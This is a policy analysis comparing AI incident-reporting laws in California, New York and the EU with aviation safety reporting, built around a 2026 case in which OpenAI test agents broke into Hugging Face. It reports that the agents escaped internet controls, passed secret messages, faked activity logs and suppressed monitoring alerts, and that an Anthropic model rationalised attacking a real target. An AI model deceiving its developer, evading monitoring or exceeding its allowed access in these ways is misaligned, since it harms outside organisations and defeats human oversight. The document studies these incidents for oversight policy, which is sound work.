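Three of the four categories of critical safety incident don't seem to cover the intrusion. The categories for model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. The catastrophic risk category is slightly harder to rule out, because the dangers it lists include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But even on the looser reading of that category, the attack would have to stem from a catastrophic risk, and a search for test answers doesn't obviously pose one.

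The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July and could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. No public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Stronger evidence now makes a good case that the models used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a review by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI itself writes that the models circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet.

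The exclusion for evaluations is more contested. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour in question, and that OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking on assigned tasks, not to see whether models would deceive it and attack a real company. Their reading fits the text better. Under KQED's reading, a developer would never have to report deception during a test, when the newest models often run with the fewest safeguards.

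The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is decisive. Arnold and Llerena thought it the hardest to satisfy, since the intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. OpenAI's response weakens that argument. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the event a "warning shot" for the world, and the company stopped all work on the prototype and locked away its weights. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue now that the event revealed no material increase in risk. Still, the law's test concerns mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a company can be alarmed by an event without believing that it makes either much more likely.

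Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told California legislators on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow did not say which condition the event had not met. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

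That exchange barely touched on the deception category, the only one that could plausibly have applied. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked about 50 deaths or injuries and a billion dollars in damage. The background paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits deception, describing the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

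OpenAI's representative at the hearing declined to classify the event before the investigation was over. The representative said that "loss of control" had both technical and legal meanings, which depended on factors such as whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. Cal OES's view does not bind a court, and the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

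### Whether the EU duties applied

As in the GPT-6 Astra case, Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply to a model in internal use. Whether Article 55 applied is harder to determine, because two models were involved and only one had been released.

The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", then explained a week later that it had never been meant for release. Article 55 binds companies that put a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that, so Article 55 probably did not cover the prototype.

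The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Its agents repeated one of the prototype's attacks and copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had put the model on the EU market, Article 55 covered it, although OpenAI could argue that the version it tested internally with reduced safeguards was not the product it had released.

The event would also have to count as a serious incident, and none of the harms in the Act's definition clearly fits. A breach of data protection rules might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but OpenAI reported only limited access to private data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits much better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models were involved, so a report under the Code's five-day limit would have been due by 25 July.

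OpenAI may therefore have owed the AI Office a report about the lesser participant. Outsiders might not know if it filed one, because the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential business information. The European rules probably covered the event only because a released model took part. California's SB 53 covers models that a company never releases, but it probably did not cover this event.

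### What a compulsory report would have contained

If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report the intrusion to Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena observe that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and OpenAI had told the public more than that two weeks before the deadline. Other companies would not have seen the report. Cal OES must publish an annual overview of incidents, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

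OpenAI voluntarily published far more detail, including a dated history, excerpts from the agents' written reasoning and an attempt at an explanation. For example, the test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods when a task seemed impossible. Knowing this, other developers can check their own tests for tasks that have no solution. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that this kind of disclosure was probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

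But OpenAI chose what to disclose. Mission Local reports that the outside reviewers could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that OpenAI had not released them.

Other information came from outsiders. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in early September to an undisclosed event in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* records that researchers at Parse, a start-up, published their own reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack on 25 September. OpenAI said their findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

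A short compulsory report would not have fixed any of this. It would have required OpenAI to tell the state something by a set date, whether or not the victim had already gone public. That would have been useful, but less useful than the power to ask follow-up questions.

### What other developers found in their logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted at least one competitor to look for the same problem. Anthropic's representative told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs because of the Hugging Face incident. It found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

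Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, quotes Anthropic's figures, which show that six of 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents. The earliest was in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them.

The cause was different in Anthropic's case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models reached real systems without escaping. The models had been told that they had no internet access. One recognised that its target was real and carried on, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped.

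OpenAI's warning about its own accident led to the discovery of a different fault at Anthropic. The warning reached Anthropic within days because OpenAI had published it, whereas United's 1974 warning never reached TWA's pilots. A confidential report to Cal OES would have had the same effect only if the office had passed the warning on.

There is less evidence about other companies. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar event within days of OpenAI, but the timing alone doesn't establish that Meta found it by searching old logs. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services, according to the first letter from Rep. Casar's office. Snow told the hearing that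 California knew of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosure, not from reports required by law.

### How California responded

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

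The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost perfectly, and it does not require injuries. It fits the earlier warnings less well. In June and early July the agents were mostly attacking OpenAI's own research network, so a developer could have said that no other company's security was at stake. The definition also would not cover a model that deceives only its developer, as GPT-6 Astra did. The request was mainly for a duty to monitor, but a developer that monitors its models carefully still needs a clear rule about when to tell someone else.

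Some people were suspicious of OpenAI's motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, argued that such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs when it lobbied for fewer state rules.

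The suspicion is reasonable but easy to overstate. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, and many of its duties apply only to large ones, so most start-ups would be unaffected unless the legislature lowered the thresholds. A smaller company that trains frontier models would bear the cost, but its models could also break into other people's systems.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but that more work remained. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. Both descriptions fit what happened, so Wiener is probably right, though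 OpenAI could have disputed that the intrusion increased the risk.

SB 53's narrower scope was deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a 2025 amendment limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Such an order can direct agencies to use their existing powers, but it cannot change a definition in a statute, so the legislature would still have to vote to remove the injury requirements.

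### What a single case can show

OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented, but the office that receives incident reports concluded that the law did not require a report. If the office read the law correctly, this one case is enough to show a gap in the law's definition of a reportable incident, and better enforcement would not have changed the result.

The case is much weaker evidence of how often such events happen. The public knows only about the events that victims noticed, developers chose to publish or journalists uncovered. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies how many times in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events they disclosed to anyone. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether the laws miss a few events or hundreds.

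The Hugging Face intrusion is also weak evidence about whether companies will keep disclosing voluntarily. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the attack and was investigating it, so silence would have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of good faith, since two of its three victims had noticed nothing. The German website case is evidence against good faith.

Finally, a broader law might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own security staff saw the June alert, knew the system and let the test continue. A state official reading a two-line summary would have had to spot a danger those staff had missed and persuade OpenAI to stop the test before 11 July.

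## Why people report: confidentiality, immunity and liability

A pilot who reports an honest mistake to ASRS can often avoid the penalty for it. None of the AI laws offers similar leniency to developers that report. A developer risks a fine if it doesn't report an incident, but its report may help someone sue it.

### One pilot's report

In *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay on AI incident reporting, Gabriel Accascina, who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes once clipping the corner of tightly controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing dangerous happened, but he had broken a rule, and the FAA can fine pilots for that or suspend their licences. He reported the incident to ASRS.

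An ASRS form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's staff use it to contact the reporter if they have questions, then send it back without keeping a copy, according to the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, an earlier edition of the circular that sets the programme's rules. NASA also de-identifies the rest of the report. A still older edition, *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, gave 72 hours as the normal time for de-identification if NASA had no questions. After that, NASA cannot give the reporter's name to the FAA, an employer or a court, because it no longer has it.

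The FAA may still learn of the violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, therefore forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA will also waive the penalty if the pilot meets the four conditions in the current circular, AC 00-46F, which NASA summarises:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
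- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the 10 days can also run from the date when the pilot became aware of the violation, or should have. The pilot has to prove the date, which is one reason to keep the returned strip. The waiver removes only the penalty, according to the law firm Shackelford, so the FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rule. That finding rules out another waiver for five years.

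Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA forwards them, with the reporter's name, to the responsible agencies. If a pilot reports a deliberate violation that is not a crime, the FAA can still punish it but has to prove it without the report, because the regulation's only exceptions are accidents and criminal offences. Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, a flight-training site's guide to the rules, groups deliberate violations with accidents and crimes as unprotected, which is right about the waiver but not about the use of the report.

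AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. This helps NASA, which gets reports from pilots who would not have filed out of public spirit, and gets them while the pilots still remember the details.

The waiver has been fairly narrow for most of the programme's life because the FAA cut back the original immunity in 1979. Opponents told Congress that removing the immunity would harm safety, but reporting still grew. The programme now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's newsletter for the programme, *CALLBACK*. The aviation news service AIN (2025) gives a monthly average of 11,000 for 2025. At that rate, the year's total would be about 130,000, roughly four times the number in 1997. Part of the increase comes from airline programmes that send NASA copies of their own reports, so individual pilots have not necessarily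 become four times as willing to report. But limited immunity has evidently been enough to keep them reporting.

### Just culture and the airline programmes

The waiver follows the principle of just culture, which the EU's aviation regulation 376/2014 defines more precisely. The regulation protects actions and decisions in line with a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Protection depends on how people behaved, whatever the outcome. A mechanic who makes an ordinary slip should not be punished even if it causes serious damage, but one who knowingly skips an inspection should not be protected even if the aircraft lands safely.

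Many American airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a committee decides which kind of case a report describes. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA each have a representative on the committee, and all three must agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If they accept it, the FAA takes no enforcement action over the event and the airline does not use the report to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, alcohol or drugs, deliberate falsehood, or intentional disregard for safety. According to the FAA's circular on these programmes, *AC 120-66C* (2020), their main purpose is to identify hazards so that someone can correct them.

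People trust ASRS because it removes their identities from their reports. An ASAP committee knows who reported, so it can send a crew for retraining or ask the airline to rewrite a checklist, and employees trust it because their union has a vote. Participation in an ASAP is also easier to lose. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs one for charter operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Both numbers had fallen, which the foundation took as a sign that its members' fixes were working. But it also planned to watch for "reporting fatigue", and when reports fell earlier that year it had told AIN that participation might have dropped.

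Compulsory reporting can also come with this kind of protection, but the AI laws require reports without providing it. In European aviation, Regulation 376/2014 makes many reports compulsory and forbids employers to penalise staff for what they report. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from the report, unless the case involves wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

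### When the reporter is a company

In aviation, the person who saw the event usually files the report, risks the penalty and benefits from any waiver of it. In an AI company, these roles are split. An engineer might notice that an agent has got onto the internet, but executives and lawyers decide whether to tell the state, and the company pays any fine.

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under the law if they don't. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeated failures is not much more of a deterrent. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For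 a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million.

The size of a fine matters less if nobody is likely to discover the failure. Other people can often notice an aviation incident, because controllers watch radar and several crew members share a cockpit. But nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its agents probed the company's research network in June 2026. A developer that hid such an event would run little risk of a fine, even if the law covered it.

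SB 53 exempts reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them through a records request. This removes one reason for companies to write vaguely. But the law lets Cal OES pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, which might act against the company. SB 53 has no equivalent of 14 CFR 91.25, which generally bars the FAA from using reports made to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in enforcement actions. De-identifying reports would not help much either, because so few companies train frontier models that a description of the event could easily reveal which company was involved.

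Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve a report. But the statement is in the preamble to a voluntary code, and the AI Office can still investigate the facts that a report describes.

California also lets members of the public, including a developer's engineers, report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review the others. The channel is still useful because a company that knows its staff can report an incident has more reason to report it first. This incentive is stronger if staff can report without losing their jobs.

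### SB 53's whistleblower rules

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a danger, or to use contracts to prevent such disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must send them monthly updates on its response. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees.

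The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably cover a member of OpenAI's safety staff who saw GPT-6 Astra inventing obstacles, but perhaps not a product engineer who saw the same thing, and the word "employee" seems to exclude contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law bans retaliation and requires companies to set up an anonymous channel. But the narrowing is a real weakness, since anyone who works with a model may be the first to notice a problem.

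The law also protects only disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the covered group with authority to investigate or correct the problem, which leaves out Cal OES. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. But it would not clearly protect someone who reports a worrying event that the company had no legal duty to report or prevent, and most AI near misses are of this kind.

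European protection is broader in some respects. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors, and protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But it too only protects people who report breaches of the law.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Some of it reportedly concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A company has good reason to protect such details because they could help someone break into its systems.

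OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not explain what the three researchers had shared.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of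 its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI withheld judgement on the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. But he noted that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private third parties, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

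Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Even if OpenAI is, the case gives other employees a reason to keep quiet. They have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside organisation, and because OpenAI has not explained what was unacceptable about it, they cannot be sure what is allowed. Before he wrote to NASA, Accascina could look up his position, including the deadline and the kinds of event for which he would lose his protection. NASA also removes identifying details after it receives a report, so a pilot does not have to judge alone what to leave out, whereas Balesni apparently had to decide for himself what was too sensitive to share.

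The three would have had a stronger legal position if they had taken a serious safety concern to the Attorney General. But an employee who wants the company to repair a test environment may not want to start a law enforcement investigation. The Attorney General was by then conducting one, and had sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the firings became public.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar events, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its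 practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI supplied some of the most damaging material. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone notes that Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's disclosures, one about internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and one about more capable models becoming harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that a frank research report may become an exhibit in court.

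The lawsuit also shows that withholding information carries legal risk. Bonta accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint describes the company's answers to the subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, self-serving blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If OpenAI had handed over everything, it would have avoided this accusation, but it would also have given the state more evidence for its other accusations.

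OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He said OpenAI would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office, but objected that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", in the words of The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

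Anthropic's intrusions show that he has a point about the wider problem. Suing the company with the longest public record of incidents could lead others to disclose fewer of theirs. But the lawsuit is not simply a punishment for candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and the complaint focuses on what OpenAI did before that announcement. Anthropic, whose disclosure was more clearly voluntary, is not a defendant.

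Aviation's rules would not have protected OpenAI from this lawsuit either. An intrusion that harms an uninvolved company is closer to an accident than to a near miss, and ASRS does not protect reports of accidents. But a system like ASRS would have let an OpenAI employee confidentially report the warnings from May and June.

### The dispute over immunity

Supporters of protecting people who report incidents argue, as witnesses did after the TWA 514 crash, that people do not volunteer information that will get them punished. Accascina argues that AI developers likewise need somewhere to share failures without every report leading to an enforcement action, a lawsuit or a public relations crisis. He was responding to a proposal from the Linux Foundation, an open-source software organisation, for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) through which AI companies would report security incidents to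 one another.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's essay, replied in August 2026 that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity. He argued that lawmakers and voters would be reluctant to offer AI providers the same, especially after that summer's escapes. He also doubted that a body relying on volunteered evidence would have any leverage, since outsiders cannot watch AI agents as controllers watch aircraft. Accascina called this a good point and answered only that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now.

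Opponents of immunity can add that pilots and AI companies have very different reasons to be careful. A pilot may die in a crash, so waiving a fine hardly weakens the motive to fly safely. An AI developer's mistakes can mainly harm outsiders, as they did at Hugging Face, and a rich company can survive a penalty that would end a pilot's career. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to invest in better test environments beforehand. If it could escape liability by filing a report, it might find it cheaper to report accidents than to prevent them.

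That argument is strong against broad immunity, but aviation extends leniency to companies as well as individuals. The circular on ASAP describes an FAA policy of forgoing enforcement when a company detects its own violation, tells the agency and promptly corrects the problem so that it does not recur. This leaves the incentive to prevent harm largely intact, since the company must still pay for the fix and its victims can still sue.

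An AI law could copy this by waiving its own fines for developers that report promptly and correct the fault. The public would lose little, but the waiver would also do little to encourage reporting, because a developer with billions in revenue is unlikely to hide an incident for fear of a $1 million fine. It is more likely to fear a lawsuit like Bonta's, claims from victims, or lost customers. To change its decision, immunity would have to cover some of those larger risks, which also give it the strongest reason to prevent harm.

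### Protecting the reporter or the report

A narrower option is to protect the individual employees who report, as ASRS does. They could report near misses to a public body with no enforcement powers, and their employer could not punish them for it unless they had acted recklessly or lied. The company would remain fully liable for its conduct. The legislature would have to protect more employees than SB 53 does and drop the catastrophic risk condition. It would also have to let employees include confidential technical details and require the receiving body to keep them secret. That would partly address OpenAI's concern about sensitive information, because employees would have an authorised recipient and less reason to choose their own.

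Protection from dismissal would not give AI employees everything that pilots get. A pilot who files a report may avoid losing a licence, but an AI engineer usually faces no personal penalty that a regulator could waive. Engineers may also own shares in the company they are reporting on. The protection would make reporting less risky but give them little incentive to do it, so an AI incident reporting system would depend more on conscience than ASRS does.

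The law could also protect the report while leaving the company's conduct open to challenge. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for mandatory reports of major cyberattacks, takes this approach. Courts may not admit these reports as evidence, and regulators generally may not punish a company using information they got only from its report. Anyone can still use other evidence to prove fault. American law similarly keeps the NTSB's findings out of damages suits.

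Barring the use of incident reports in enforcement would hinder enforcement more in AI than in aviation, because there is less other evidence. The FAA can often reconstruct a flight from radar recordings, but the logs that show what an AI agent did usually belong to the developer. If the law also barred information derived from the report, as 14 CFR 91.25 does, a prosecutor who learned of an incident from the report might never be able to act on it. A better rule for AI would exclude only the report itself and leave logs and witnesses open to subpoena. Companies would then have less protection than pilots, but they could still describe a cause candidly without that description being used as evidence against them.

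Legal protection for incident reports should not let a developer hide an incident from its victims. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could not have secured their systems if the company had kept the incidents secret. A rule that protected only confidential filings would also give OpenAI a reason to send its next account to the state and publish nothing. Competitors would then not be prompted to search their own logs, as Anthropic was. The law could instead protect a report only if the developer also publishes a version that other companies can use.

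## What a report contains and who analyses it

Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read the reports sent to ASRS, and they can call the reporter if something is unclear. An AI incident report to California or New York needs only four short items, and probably neither state has a comparable team to read it.

### How ASRS processes a report

About 85% of reports to ASRS come through airlines' own reporting programmes, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew approval for the system's forms.

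According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days, put it into a broad category and decide how much more work it needs. They also pick out urgent hazards, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, so that a warning can go out before the full analysis is finished. In 2018 AOPA reported that seven categories of problem required immediate action.

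Several people may report the same event, so the analysts combine their reports into one record. They then choose some records for detailed analysis. If an account is unclear, an analyst can call the reporter, but only until NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name on it. On a call, the reporter may mention things they left off the form, such as what they expected to happen.

The analyst also codes the event with standard terms for what went wrong and what contributed to it. Once the coding has been checked, NASA adds the de-identified record to a public database and destroys the original. The standard terms let a researcher find similar cases even if the reporters described them in different words. When the NTSB wanted to know about ground incidents at New York's JFK airport, for example, NASA's staff searched the database on its behalf.

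The analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them and have flown over 90 different aircraft. Someone without that experience might have concluded from the United crew's October 1974 report that the pilots were careless, while a pilot would have been more likely to see that the chart and the clearance made the mistake easy to make.

The contract for processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, or less than $25 a report. It costs so little partly because most reports get only the initial screening. Less than 20% enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, and about 7% appear online, according to AOPA.

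ASRS analysts are good at judging what a report means, but they don't establish whether it is true. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that the agency does not verify the reports. The FAA points out that flight recorders show even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and that some reporters may play down their own part in an event.

### Recorded flight data

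Airlines can make up for some of these weaknesses with recordings. In a flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline regularly collects data from the recorders on its aircraft. Software converts the data into heights, speeds and angles, and picks out flights that went outside limits the airline has set. The airline looks for trends, reviews them with FAA inspectors at least every three months, and changes its training or procedures. The FAA's 2026 filing *Supporting Statement A* reports 57 of these programmes.

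Pilots can only report events they notice, while FOQA can find events that nobody in the cockpit noticed. But flight recorder data can't show why the crew acted as they did, so airlines need both pilot reports and recorder data.

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) combines written reports and flight data from many airlines. Since 2007 MITRE, a research organisation, has analysed the airlines' data as a trusted intermediary between them and the FAA, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. In the programme's early days, the Flight Safety Foundation explained that analysts could query de-identified data on the airlines' servers together with government data. An airline could then compare its own record with the industry's. Contributing operators now account for 99% of operations in American airspace.

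People's reports and surveillance data can give very different counts of close calls. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington National airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's safety data specialists collected evidence of earlier close calls, and Price (2026) presented it to the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. People had filed an average of just over 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. One surveillance system had recorded 390 encounters a month in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Another had recorded about six a month within 500 feet.

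The written reports described causes, including complex airspace, poor communication with controllers and helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes. The recordings showed how common the encounters were. Together they made a strong case for changing the helicopter route. But Price reports that the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data and that some of the systems had never been used to track close encounters. There was no standard definition of a close encounter. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

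For AI developers, the equivalent of flight data is the logs of what their agents did. Anthropic's review of its test logs worked much like FOQA, because it searched records of routine activity for events that nobody had reported. But agent logs are less dependable than flight recordings, which pilots cannot easily rewrite in flight. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs before the Hugging Face break-in. Logs are also harder to search. An airline can search for flights that exceeded a set descent speed, but no simple number indicates deception. None of the AI laws creates an intermediary like MITRE that could look for the same problem in several companies' logs.

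### What an AI report must contain

Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting form in California has four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The second item is the developer's reason for thinking it has to report, which may include little about why the incident happened. The fourth gives the state a rough idea of who else is at risk, since customers cannot encounter a problem in a model that only its developer uses.

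The European Commission's template for general-purpose models is much more detailed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items. The first seven belong in the initial report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The other two are an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. A signatory of the Code of Practice must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

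*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, offers a way to judge these forms. It divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. Cognitive factors concern how the agent handled the task, such as when it misunderstood a request. To tell these factors apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, including the prompts it received and its written reasoning, as well as documentation of the system and details of the tools it used.

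Anthropic's intrusions had at least two kinds of causes. The test environment's internet connection and the false statement that the models had no internet access were contextual factors. A cognitive factor was that one model reasoned that a real target was part of a simulation. Someone who knew only that a model had broken into a company during a test could not have separated these causes. They need different fixes, because engineers can disconnect a test environment in an afternoon but may need to retrain a model that explains away evidence that its target is real.

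| Question about the cause | California and New York | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | A short statement | The chain of events |
| Which model was it? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Yes |
| What had people asked the model to do? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | The inputs, as part of the root cause analysis |
| How did the model reason about the task? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | The relevant outputs, but not necessarily the full reasoning |
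| Did its training contribute? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Yes, if the provider identifies training as a factor |
| Which safeguards failed? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Yes |
| Had something similar nearly happened before? | Only if the developer chooses to include it | Yes, if the provider's monitoring found a connected pattern |

The advantage of the state forms is that a company can complete them in an hour while its engineers are still dealing with the emergency. A short first report is also normal in aviation. But California does not require the developer to add to its report later, so the state might never learn the cause. The reporting provisions of SB 53 also do not require the developer to keep its logs or answer questions.

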